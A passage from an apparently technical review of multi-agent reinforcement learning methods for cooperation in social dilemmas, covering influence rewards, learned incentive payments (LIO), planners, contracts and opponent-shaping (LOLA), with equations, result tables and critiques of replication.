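r_k = α × e_k + β × c_k,

where e_k is its reward from the environment, c_k is its influence on the others at that step, and α and β are weights. To measure k's influence on another agent j, the algorithm follows four steps:

1. Find the probability of each of j's possible actions, given what k actually did.
2. Keep the rest of the situation the same, replace k's action with an alternative, and find j's probabilities again. Repeat this for other alternatives.
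3. Average the results, weighting each of k's actions by how likely k was to choose it. The average describes how j would act if it did not know what k had done.
4. Measure how far j's probabilities in step 1 diverge from this average.

Adding up the results for all the other agents gives

c_k = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ].

Here s_j is j's situation, p(a_j | a_k, s_j) is the distribution from step 1, and p(a_j | s_j) is the average from step 3. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions p and q is the sum of p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)) over all actions a. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

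Suppose k either walks toward the orchard or stands still, with equal probability, while j either goes to the orchard or keeps cleaning the river. If k walks, j goes to the orchard with probability 0.9. If k stands still, that probability is 0.1. The average is 0.5, so when k walks it earns an influence reward of

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

Standing still earns the same amount. If j took no notice of k, both actions would earn zero.

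If k walks only one time in ten, the average probability that j goes to the orchard falls to 0.18. Walking then earns k about 1.24 and standing still about 0.03, so a rare action that others respond to brings a large bonus. But the reward averages only 0.15 over all k's choices, and it would be zero if k always did the same thing.

Jaques and colleagues proved that this average equals, in expectation, the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. They expected agents whose actions had high mutual information to coordinate better. They rewarded each action separately so that an agent could more easily learn which of its actions had an effect.

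The example also shows a weakness of this reward. In the first case, where k is equally likely to walk or stand still, every number would be the same if j responded the other way round, going to the orchard when k stood still and staying at the river when k walked. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) objects more generally that this divergence cannot capture how another agent's behaviour changes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) similarly notes that agents earn the reward whether or not their influence benefits themselves or their targets.

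Jaques and colleagues first tried the influence reward in a simple game in which one agent starts out trapped in a box. The other agent can open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. After training, agents without the reward never opened the box, while agents with it did so in 88 percent of episodes, usually within the first few steps. The reward worked as intended, but in this game the only action that strongly influenced the trapped agent also helped it.

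### Basic influence

The main experiments trained groups of five agents with the A3C algorithm. Each compared influence agents with plain A3C agents and with an ablation, which had the same extra information or network parts but no influence reward. The ablation shows whether an improvement comes from the reward or from the other changes.

In the first experiment, only some agents are influencers. They act first at each step, and the others can take those actions into account when choosing their own. Calculating influence requires direct access to the other agents' policies during training. In an ablation, agents can see what others do, even outside their normal field of view, but get no bonus for influence. Seeing others' actions helped, but the influence agents eventually earned significantly more in both games.

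Jaques and colleagues examined a successful Cleanup group with a single influencer. The influencer moved only to go after an apple, while the other agents wandered around waiting for apples to appear. Its movement therefore signaled the presence of an apple to an agent that could not see it. When the influencer turned away from the orchard, an agent at the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this signaling to the waggle dance of honeybees.

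This signal can save the other agents wasted trips, but it does not give them a reason to clean. Part of the improvement in Cleanup may therefore come from better information rather than a greater willingness to work for the group. Jaques and colleagues infer from the higher collective return that the agents learned to cooperate, but either explanation could account for that increase. In the best Cleanup setting, the influenced agents also received the bonus, so they had a reason to respond to the influencer.

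### Influence through messages

In the second experiment, each agent also sends a symbol at every step, and the others receive it at the next step. The symbols have no built-in meaning, and agents are not penalized for sending them. The best settings used nine symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. Earlier studies had found that self-interested agents do not learn to use such symbols effectively.

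One part of each agent's network chooses its actions and learns only from environmental reward. Another part chooses the symbols the agent sends as messages, and it receives an influence reward when a symbol changes what another agent does next. Agents trained with the influence reward learned faster than agents whose messages were trained on environmental reward alone, and they received significantly more reward for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the messages on the influence reward alone.

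Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence another's actions in a non-cooperative way, but they argue that messages avoid this problem. A listener can ignore a message, and its actions depend on what has earned it reward in the past, so it should respond only to messages that contain useful information.

Two findings support this argument. An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10 percent of steps, which suggests that listeners responded selectively. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

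The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because the runs used different settings. Settings that help agents learn well could produce both higher rewards and more responsive listeners, even if the messages contributed little to the rewards.

A message that helps the listener may still harm the group. In Harvest, an agent that learns from a message where the apples are can eat more of them, although the group needs its members to eat less. The argument also assumes that agents interact repeatedly. Jaques and colleagues point out that an agent that sends unreliable messages would lose its influence over time, but that this may not protect a listener in a single encounter.

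### Influence from a learned model

In the third experiment, agents no longer need access to each other's policies. Each agent has a model of other agents, an extra part of its network that predicts everyone's next actions from their previous actions and the agent's own view. The model learns by comparing its predictions with what the others do.

An agent calculates its influence by giving the model its real action and then the alternatives, and comparing the other agents' predicted responses. Each action influences what other agents do at the next step, so all the agents can influence each other and no fixed group has to act first. An agent gets the bonus only for influencing agents it can see, because the model predicts their actions more accurately.

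The ablation keeps the model but does not use it to calculate an influence reward. Learning to predict others might help an agent even without the influence reward, because the model shares its first layer with the part of the network that chooses actions. The ablated agents did better than plain A3C, but the influence agents consistently earned more than both.

The supplement to the paper gives these final collective returns:

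| Agents | What an agent needs from the others | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | Nothing | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, from Hughes and colleagues | Their rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | Their actions and policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | Their messages and policies | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from a learned model | Their actions | 392 | 588 |

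Every version of the influence agents did better than plain A3C in both games, but none beat both of the earlier best results, which were 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. The versions with basic influence and with messages beat only the Harvest result, and the version with the learned model beat only the Cleanup result.

The learned model's weaker result in Harvest may be a side effect of rewarding agents only for influencing others they can see. Jaques and colleagues note that this could encourage agents to stay close together. In a commons, staying close together could put more pressure on each patch of apples.

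### How reliable the comparison is

The main plots show the best setting that Jaques and colleagues found for each method, with five random seeds. Choosing the best of many settings tends to exaggerate how well a method works, though they searched over settings for the baselines too. The influence agents kept their advantage when they also plotted the five best settings for each method. The advantage is therefore less likely to come from a single lucky setting, but these plots don't show how the method performs at a typical setting.

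Cleanup is particularly sensitive to these choices. In *train_baseline might not working in cleanup environment*, joonleesky (2019), a user of the games' public code, reported that agents were still earning nothing after about 20 million steps. Another commenter, evidently Jaques, replied that zero was the normal score for A3C and that the paper's higher baseline came from a very extensive search over settings. The influence agents were therefore compared with an unusually strong baseline. When joonleesky later ran inequity-averse agents five times with the same settings but different seeds, returns rose sharply in only one run, so an average over five seeds can depend heavily on a single success.

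In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues left out every run in which an agent failed to learn to collect apples. Such a run can have a very high collective return because one fewer agent is depleting the apples. The exclusion is reasonable, and Hughes and colleagues had used it before.

However, the same effect suggests another explanation for the Harvest results. Any bonus that draws agents away from eating could raise the group's return, even one that has nothing to do with other agents. Comparing the influence reward with such a bonus would help to test this.

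Jaques and colleagues also multiplied each group's return by its equality, and the influence agents still did better than the baselines and ablations. By contrast, when they trained agents to value the others' total reward as well as their own, the collective return rose, but the agents divided it as unevenly as McKee and colleagues' altruists did. In Cleanup, every such group that earned more than 20 in total had at least one agent that earned zero or less.

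### Attempts to reproduce the result

Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, came closest to an independent replication. They trained groups of five agents in both games using PPO instead of A3C, and calculated influence from a learned model. They also trained agents with a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent when it wrongly predicts what it will see next. This bonus is a useful comparison because it does not specifically reward effects on others.

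In Cleanup, the influence agents did only slightly better than independent PPO agents and about as well as the curious ones. A varied population of agents with social value orientations, which can observe others' rewards, did far better than all three. In Harvest, the influence, curious and independent agents performed about equally well.

Xiang and colleagues trained for at most one million steps, so their results do not refute the original ones and mainly show that influence does not help quickly. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), which used the influence reward as a baseline in both games, cites the original paper for an estimate that the influence reward needs about 100 million training steps, compared with about 5 million for its own method. In the original Cleanup and Harvest experiments, the algorithm often took many millions of steps just to raise the influence bonus to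 its full weight.

*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) combined curiosity with empowerment, a reward for having control over what happens next. Jaques and colleagues describe influence as a social form of empowerment. Using PPO with untuned settings, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the results in Cleanup or Harvest. The guide to timf34's version of the games includes a command for training agents with the learned model, but it shows only untuned PPO results and lists A3C as "untested".

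*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) compares published results instead of running the influence agents again. It cites a Cleanup score of about 250 for inequity-averse agents after 160 million steps and 200 for influence agents after 300 million. The 200 is for basic influence, and the comparison omits the learned-model version, which finished at 392. No one appears to have published an independent replication of any version using the original algorithm and a similar amount of training.

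### Making influence useful to a team

Later researchers have tried to reward only influence that helps. In *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) redefined influence as progress in closing the gap between teammates' current behaviour and their targets, and added a bonus for exploring new joint behaviour. In one task, two agents must push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time. Their method scored 147 on average over ten runs, against 87 for the original influence reward. In another task, where both agents must reach the same room, their method had a success rate of 68 percent, against 25 percent for the original reward. The exploration bonus may account for part of the difference.

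*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses two problems with the original reward: an action may affect a teammate only several steps later, and strong influence may harm the team. For example, stepping aside can let a teammate reach a good position three moves later, while blocking its path changes its behaviour immediately but harms the team.

The method uses a learned model of the environment to predict where teammates will be over the next three steps, first after the agent's real action and then after each of 64 alternatives. The agent's influence score is the average difference between the first prediction and the others. The algorithm multiplies this score by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, which is higher when the team is doing better than expected.

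They tested the method in a game where a team of five agents chases prey:

| Method | Final team return |
|---|---|
| No influence reward | 34.1 |
| Original influence reward | 42.9 |
| MAGIC, one step ahead | 41.8 |
| MAGIC, without the gate | 47.3 |
| MAGIC, full version | 57.6 |

Both changes helped, and looking further ahead made the larger difference. But predicting too far ahead lowers performance because the model's errors build up. On three maps from the computer game StarCraft, the average win rate was 88.8 percent with a three-step prediction and 68.2 percent with a ten-step one.

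Other recent work also combines influence with a second source of reward. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann et al., 2025) rewards both influence and curiosity to encourage groups of agents to explore. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, rewards a vehicle based on both its influence on another vehicle's next action and how much that action benefits the team.

The gate in MAGIC and the team benefit in *CARGO* both require a common objective, which agents in Cleanup and Harvest do not have. If the gate used an agent's own reward, the bonus would favour influence that benefits that agent, even at the others' expense. Using the group's total reward would require the agent to know what the others earn, a requirement Jaques and colleagues had set out to remove. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, agents estimate others' rewards from what they observe, and such estimates might let an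 agent judge whether its influence helps.

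## Escape Room: learning what to pay others

The influence bonus of Jaques and colleagues rewards an agent for changing what others do, even if the change helps nobody. An agent that can pay others can instead reward only the actions that benefit it, but it has to learn which actions those are and how much to pay for them. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* introduced Escape Room, a small game that isolates this problem, and Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method for solving it.

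### The price of pulling a lever

Escape Room, or ER(N, M), has N agents in a room with a lever and a door. At each step, every agent chooses to be at the lever, at the door or at the starting position. The door opens only when at least M agents pull the lever, and any agent that then goes through it gets a reward of 10 and ends the episode. An agent gets a reward of −1 for going to the lever, and for any other move if fewer than M agents are pulling. Staying in place gives a reward of 0. If nobody leaves, the episode ends after five steps.

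The group does best when M agents pull and the rest leave together, for a total of 10(N − M) − M. This total is 9 in ER(2, 1), 8 in ER(3, 2) and 17 in ER(5, 3).

In ER(2, 1), the agent that pulls the lever loses 1 so that the other can leave and gain 10. Each would rather wait for the other to pull, and if both wait, both earn nothing. If the agent that leaves gives the puller more than 1, pulling becomes better than waiting. For example, if it gives 2, it keeps 8 and the puller ends up with 1.

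Escape Room does not meet the formal conditions for a social dilemma, because the agents need to divide the work, as agents do in Cleanup, rather than all do the same thing. If both agents in ER(2, 1) only ever pull the lever, each loses 1, which is worse than if both had stayed put. Payments let both agents gain in a single episode, whereas without them both could gain only by taking turns over many episodes, for an average of 4.5 each.

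### Why a payment action is hard to learn

The simplest approach is to add a gifting action, as Lupu and Precup did in Harvest. Suppose the second agent in ER(2, 1) already pulls the lever in some episodes. In one of those episodes, the first agent earns 10 if it pays nothing and 8 if it pays 2. Reinforcement learning compares returns within an episode, so the first agent learns to stop paying. Paying does lead the second agent to pull the lever more often, but only after policy updates, often many episodes later, so the learning algorithm does not credit that benefit to the payment.

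An experiment with a one-sided version of the game, where only one agent can pay and only the other can pull, supports this explanation. An agent with an ordinary payment action failed to get its partner to pull. A second agent kept its payments fixed for many episodes and then learned only from how well it did at the end of that period. It learned to pay for pulling, but slowly.

### How LIO learns what to pay

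A LIO agent has two separate parts. Its policy chooses ordinary actions. Its incentive function, a neural network, takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' chosen actions, and sets a payment to each of them between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. At each step, agent j receives its environmental reward plus whatever the other agents pay it.
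2. Each agent updates its policy to increase this combined reward. If θ_j describes agent j's policy before the update and θ_j′ describes it afterwards, then θ_j′ depends on the payments that j received.
3. The agents play a fresh episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent i adjusts the parameters of its incentive function, η_i, to increase its own environmental return in the fresh episode, minus a coefficient α times the amount it paid out in the first one.

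Leaving aside the cost, the adjustment in step 4 follows the gradient

∂J_i/∂η_i = Σ_j (∂θ_j′/∂η_i) × (∂J_i/∂θ_j′),

where J_i is agent i's environmental return in the fresh episode and the sum runs over the other agents. The first factor describes how different payments would have changed agent j's new policy. The second describes how a change in that policy would affect agent i. Agent i therefore learns to pay more for whatever moves the others' policies in a direction that benefits it.

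The fresh episode lets the payer measure the effect of its payments after the recipient has learned from them. In the one-sided Escape Room, when a variant of LIO used a single episode for both updates, the payer paid more than it needed to and earned less. LOLA, the learning rule of Foerster and colleagues, instead predicts the other agent's next update.

### A proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma

The analysis of LIO uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma as Altmann and colleagues' token example, with R = −1, P = −2, T = 0 and S = −3. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

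Suppose an agent pays its partner c for cooperating and d for defecting. At each update, the partner's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to c − d − 1. The payer always benefits when its partner is more likely to cooperate, so the payer's updates raise c and lower d. Once c exceeds d by more than 1, the partner gains by cooperating and learns to do so. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, which proves that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

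The calculation also shows an advantage of LIO over trial and error. A payment of 0.5 is too small to make cooperation worthwhile, so an agent that only observed its partner's choices might conclude that paying was useless. But the payment slows the partner's drift toward defection, and LIO's gradient accounts for this effect, so LIO raises the payment.

The proof assumes exact gradients, agents with no memory of earlier rounds and, most importantly, payments that cost the payer nothing. *CoopEval* cites a 2005 analysis by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, in which players pay out of their own payoffs. They showed that promises of payment do not secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player makes them unilaterally.

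In experiments with estimated gradients and a memory of the previous round, pairs of LIO agents earned a combined total of about −2 per round, which is the best possible and matches the published results for LOLA. But when a LIO agent played against an ordinary policy-gradient agent, the ordinary agent learned to cooperate while the LIO agent defected, for a combined total of about −3. If the LIO agent's payment was just above 1, the cooperator earned hardly more than the −2 it would have received if both had defected, and the LIO agent ended with about −1.

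### Results in Escape Room

The researchers ran each method 20 times in ER(2, 1) and ER(3, 2). Some baselines had an added action for giving rewards to other agents, in either fixed or variable amounts.

| Agents | Total reward in ER(2, 1) and ER(3, 2) |
|---|---|
| Independent policy gradient | Negative |
| Policy gradient with a payment action | Succeeded in some runs, with high variance |
| LOLA with a payment action | Succeeded in some runs, with high variance |
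| LIO | Near the best possible totals of 9 and 8 |
| Fully decentralised LIO | Solved both games, but more slowly |

LIO also reached the best total in ER(5, 3). In the one-sided game, a LIO payer paired with an ordinary learner came close to the maximum of 9, whereas LOLA found the cooperative solution in only 2 of 20 runs.

The incentive functions learned to reward pulling and almost nothing else. By the end of training, the agent that went through the door received hardly any incentives. In the one-sided game, however, the puller's average reward was below zero even with incentives included, so it would have done better by staying put. It had explored less as training went on, and once it had a strong habit of pulling, it kept pulling even when the incentives no longer made up for the reward it lost by doing so.

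In the standard version of LIO, each agent has direct access to the other agents' policies. In the fully decentralised version, each agent estimates another's policy by finding the parameters that make the other agent's observed actions most likely, and then simulates the update that agent would make. The agent giving incentives still has to know what the other observes, what rewards it gets and that it learns by policy gradient.

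### Results in Cleanup

For Cleanup, the researchers trained pairs of agents on two small maps, one 7 by 7 squares and the other 10 by 10. They removed the fining beam and stopped agents from turning, so an agent had to go to the river to clean. Each episode lasted 50 steps, and each method had five runs.

On both maps, LIO agents collected significantly more apples than independent actor-critic agents, actor-critic agents with a payment action, and agents with Hughes and colleagues' guilt penalty. LIO's results came close to those of a single controller trained to maximise the pair's total reward. The paper presents these results as learning curves without final scores, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

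One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other ate nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Ordinary actor-critic agents also learned to clean, but then both rushed to the apples.

To find out which behavior the eating agent was rewarding, the researchers paired it with three scripted partners at different points in training. One cleaned successfully, one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one moved around in the river without cleaning. In several tests up to episode 35,000, the eating agent rewarded successful cleaning significantly more than missing. After episode 40,000, it also rewarded misses. By then its real partner rarely missed, so it may have stopped distinguishing the two through lack of practice.

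Two agents are an easy test of free-riding because the one that pays for cleaning gets most of the benefit. In a larger group, each agent would prefer another agent to pay the cleaner.

### Who bears the cost

LIO leaves the cost of payments out of the policy's reward because the policy does not decide what to pay. The cost appears only in the incentive function's objective, and its weight α is difficult to set. If α is too large, payments fall to zero before either agent has learned what payments can achieve. If α is zero, agents may make useless payments.

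A one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above shows why. Suppose the partner cooperates half the time and has a learning rate of 0.001. If the payer raises its payment for cooperation by 1, the partner's probability of cooperating rises by an extra 0.001 at the next update, which is worth 0.002 to the payer. But the raise immediately costs the payer 0.5 on average. Paying could still be worthwhile over hundreds of updates, but LIO looks only one update ahead, so an agent that counted the full cost would stop paying.

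In Cleanup, α was 0.0001, so paying out 1 counted the same as losing a ten-thousandth of an apple. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, α was zero. In Escape Room, the cost of paying others had its full weight, but the incentive function learned from it at a tenth of the rate it used for the benefits.

This makes the comparison between LIO and agents with a payment action uneven, because those agents bore the full cost of what they gave. LIO's advantage in Cleanup may come partly from payments that cost the giver almost nothing, like the budgeted gifts in Harvest. The payments do not inflate the results, since the researchers counted only apples.

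LIO also assumes that recipients cannot refuse a payment. Its designers suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept some payments and reject others, depending on how it judges the payer.

### A planner that pays the players

Payments can also come from outside the group. Two years before LIO, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, trained a planning agent that observes the players' actions and gives each player an extra reward or punishment. The planner tries to maximise

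V(θ_1 + Δθ_1, …, θ_N + Δθ_N),

where V is the players' total reward from the game and Δθ_i is player i's next update, which depends on the planner's payments. Like a LIO agent, the planner looks one update ahead, but it aims to benefit the whole group.

The tests used pairs of simple learners that initially cooperated a quarter of the time. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs. In the third row, the planner was switched off after those episodes and the learners continued for another 4,000.

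| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner, then switched off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner with estimated returns | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

The planner first learned to reward cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it switched to punishing defection, which required fewer incentives because players rarely defected. Cooperation continued without the planner only in Stag Hunt, where joint hunting is already an equilibrium. In the other two games, at least one player could gain by defecting.

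A planner that could only move rewards from one player to another did worst in Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the players there need a stronger reason to hunt together rather than forage together. Redistribution cannot provide one, because it leaves the total reward for each outcome unchanged. The results varied widely between runs, which suggests that some pairs learned to hunt and others did not.

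The last row gives reason for caution about more complex games, where a planner has to estimate returns from experience. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner with estimated returns also gave out about four times as much reward and punishment per round as the planner with exact values.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) turned LIO into a planner called MetaGrad. The score is the group's total reward minus the planner's payments, so the best possible score in ER(5, 2) is about 26. Three agents get 10 each, two pullers lose 1 each, and the planner pays each puller slightly more than 1. MetaGrad reached the best possible score in both ER(5, 2) and ER(10, 5), where it is about 40. In ER(2, 1), it learned to pay the puller just enough and the other agent nothing.

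A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning failed in Escape Room for the same reason that agents with a payment action did. One version of this planner succeeded in one of eight runs, but that run used the same random seed as the search for good settings. Baumann and colleagues' method learned more slowly than MetaGrad in ER(2, 1) and became unstable. In two-agent Cleanup, MetaGrad paid one agent to clean while the other ate, and the pair earned far more than under the ordinary planner.

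Yang and colleagues also used MetaGrad to set income taxes in a simulated economy where agents gather materials, trade and build houses. The objective was to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. MetaGrad outperformed both an ordinary reinforcement learning planner and the US federal tax schedule, mainly by raising productivity. The ordinary planner did better against MetaGrad here than in Escape Room, probably because agents earn something at any tax rate, so the planner always gets some feedback.

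One run showed the danger of looking only one update ahead. The agents had already learned to work in an economy without taxes. MetaGrad began by taxing the most skilled agents heavily, which made incomes nearly equal and quickly raised the planner's score. The agents then learned to work less, and productivity collapsed. The economy recovered after the planner changed its tax rates.

### Sharing rewards by role

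In Escape Room and Cleanup, agents have to settle who does which job. LIO does not address this directly, and its agents may keep swapping jobs. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces RESVO, a method meant to make the division of work more stable. Each agent learns what fraction of its reward to pass to every other agent and what fraction to keep. The fractions an agent receives define its role, and its policy takes that role as an input. Two more terms in the training objective limit the number of distinct roles and encourage each agent's role to match its past behaviour.

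In three-player Escape Room, LIO needed about four times as many samples as RESVO to solve the game, and its agents kept swapping roles afterwards. With RESVO, one agent always went to the door and the other two always pulled the lever. Agents trained with either method learned to divide the work in two-player Cleanup, but in a ten-player version, RESVO's average reward was about twice LIO's.

The improvement seems to come more from stable roles than from dividing rewards fairly. In Escape Room, the agents pulling the lever shared their rewards with the agent at the door, not the other way round, and the sharing almost stopped once the roles settled. When Li and colleagues added roles to two earlier methods for learning to share rewards, both improved substantially in ten-player Cleanup.

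But the designer has to choose the number of roles. Cleanup has two jobs, and RESVO worked well there with a limit of two, three or four roles. With a limit of one, all the agents learned similar behaviour, and with nine, some acted almost at random. Fixed roles can also leave the same agents with the unrewarded work.

### Payments that agents can refuse

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract that transfers rewards between agents depending on their actions. If any agent rejects the contract, they all play the original game. If all accept, the transfers happen automatically, but each agent can still choose any action.

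In their Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same payoffs as LIO's, a contract might require a defector to pay a cooperator 1.5. If only one agent cooperates, both then earn −1.5. An agent now gains 0.5 by cooperating, whatever its partner does. It earns −1 instead of −1.5 if the partner cooperates, and −1.5 instead of −2 if the partner defects. Both agents have reason to accept the contract, because each expects −1 with it and −2 without it.

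Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents can observe the whole game and propose a rich enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward. In such equilibria, no agent can gain by changing its policy from any point in the game onward. A contract in Cleanup could, for example, have one agent give another a fixed amount of reward for each square of river it cleans. Agents trained with contracts in Cleanup and Harvest did about as well as a single controller, or better.

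The right to refuse a contract protects agents from ending up worse off than without one, but it does not guarantee them a share of the gains. The puller in LIO's one-sided game lacked this protection and did end up worse off. In the proof's equilibria, the proposer keeps all of the improvement. In ER(2, 1), where both agents earn nothing without a contract, the proposer could offer 1 for pulling the lever and keep 9, leaving the puller with a net reward of zero.

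Detailed contracts can also be hard to write. Willis and colleagues (2025) point out that paying for individual actions requires an agent to specify a transfer for every combination of actions in every state. Their own agreements, in which agents share a fixed fraction of all rewards, are simpler but cannot target payments to the cleaner.

Language models can write contracts in plain language. In *CoopEval*, they proposed contracts for four small games and voted on which to use. The average payoff rose from 7 percent without contracts to 80 percent with them, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Repeating the games instead of adding contracts raised it to 59 percent. The models could reason from the rules about what a payment would achieve, whereas LIO has to learn this over thousands of episodes.

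### LIO when rewards change

Altmann and colleagues retested LIO in 2026 to see whether its incentives would still produce cooperation if the size of the rewards changed during training. LIO agents cooperated well in the Prisoner's Dilemma with its original payoffs. The researchers then made the rewards grow steadily, shrink, jump to a higher level or oscillate. Cooperation deteriorated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player coin-collecting game and a twelve-player version of Harvest, and persisted only in a four-player version of the coin game.

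Altmann and colleagues attribute this to LIO having to relearn its payments when the scale of rewards changes. LIO's maximum payment, like a fixed token, can also become too small. At ten times the original payoffs, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would lose 10 by cooperating, but LIO could pay it at most 3.

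## The Coin Game: anticipating how others learn

A LIO agent influences what others learn by giving them rewards. An agent that cannot give rewards can still influence what others learn through its ordinary actions, for example by refusing to cooperate with a partner that has just defected. Much of the research on this uses the Coin Game. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced the game. The same researchers also studied prosocial agents in the Stag Hunt.

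### The rules

A red player and a blue player move around a five-by-five grid. When the grid has no coin, a coin of random colour appears at a random place with probability 0.1 per step. A player collects a coin by moving onto it and gets 1 point, whatever its colour. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

Suppose both players are greedy and each is equally likely to reach any coin first. Red collects half of all coins, which is worth 0.5 points per coin that appears. One coin in four is a red coin that blue collects, which costs red 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Red's average is therefore zero, and so is blue's. The same reasoning gives the other outcomes:

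| Red's behaviour, blue's behaviour | Red's points per coin | Blue's points per coin |
|---|---|---|
| Both take only their own colour | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red takes every coin, blue only its own colour | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Both take every coin | 0 | 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with greed and fear both equal to 0.25. Lerer and Peysakhovich's trained agents produced the same ordering of payoffs. Over a whole game, two cooperative players scored 68 each, and two greedy players scored 2 each. When a greedy player met a cooperative one, the greedy player scored 109 and the cooperative player scored −56.

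Later papers often use a three-by-three grid. Agents can score low in the game for reasons unrelated to the dilemma. For example, in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), trained agents took coins so quickly that a new learner got too little reward to learn from. Centring each agent's view of the grid on that agent solved the problem.

### Adding the other agent's next update

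Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V¹ and V² be their expected returns, which depend on both. A naive learner treats θ² as fixed and takes a step of size δ in the direction that most increases its own return:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇_θ¹ V¹.

But agent 2 is also about to take a step, Δθ² = η ∇_θ² V², and its direction depends on θ¹. LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, is Foerster and colleagues' rule for taking this into account. They derive it as follows:

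1. Agent 1 tries to maximise its return after agent 2's step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²).
2. If the step is small, this is approximately V¹ + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇_θ² V¹.
3. Inserting agent 2's step gives V¹ + η (∇_θ² V²)ᵀ ∇_θ² V¹.
4. Differentiating with respect to θ¹, while holding ∇_θ² V¹ constant, gives the update

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇_θ¹ V¹ + δη (∇_θ² V¹)ᵀ ∇_θ¹∇_θ² V².

The last term is new. Its first factor is how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy, and its second is how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns.

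In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, the extra term is zero. The partner's expected reward is 1 + 3x − y, where x is the agent's probability of cooperating and y is the partner's. Cooperating lowers the partner's expected reward by 1 whatever x is, so the agent cannot change what the partner learns, and LOLA reduces to naive learning.

Repetition changes this. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability q after the partner defects and q + g after the partner cooperates, so that g measures how strongly it reciprocates. If the partner cooperates with probability y in every round, the agent cooperates at an average rate of q + gy. The average rewards per round are then

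- 1 + 3y − (q + gy) for the agent, and
- 1 + 3(q + gy) − y for the partner.

The partner now gains 3g − 1 for each unit of extra cooperation, so it learns to cooperate once g exceeds one third. A naive agent never raises g that far, because its own reward falls by y for each unit of g. LOLA adds η × (3 − g) × 3 to the gradient for g. If g starts at 0 and y at one half, the total gradient is 9η − 0.5, and g rises when η is above about 0.06. The gradient for q has no extra term, so q falls. The agent moves toward tit-for-tat as it becomes less willing to cooperate after a defection and more responsive to cooperation.

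### Results against independent learners

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table shows averages over 50 training runs.

| Pair of learners | Play consistent with tit-for-tat | Reward per round |
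|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, estimated gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, estimated gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The naive learners' rewards show that they defected almost all the time, so their figure of about 20 percent does not mean that a fifth of them reciprocated.

Two naive agents earned −1.99 each, and two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. When a LOLA agent was paired with a naive one, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive agent earned −1.54. An agent therefore earns more by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever rule its partner uses. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which assumes that its partner is a LOLA learner. It earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 a LOLA agent earned, so they found no sign of an arms race toward more elaborate anticipation. However,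 they tested only exploiters that also learn by following gradients.

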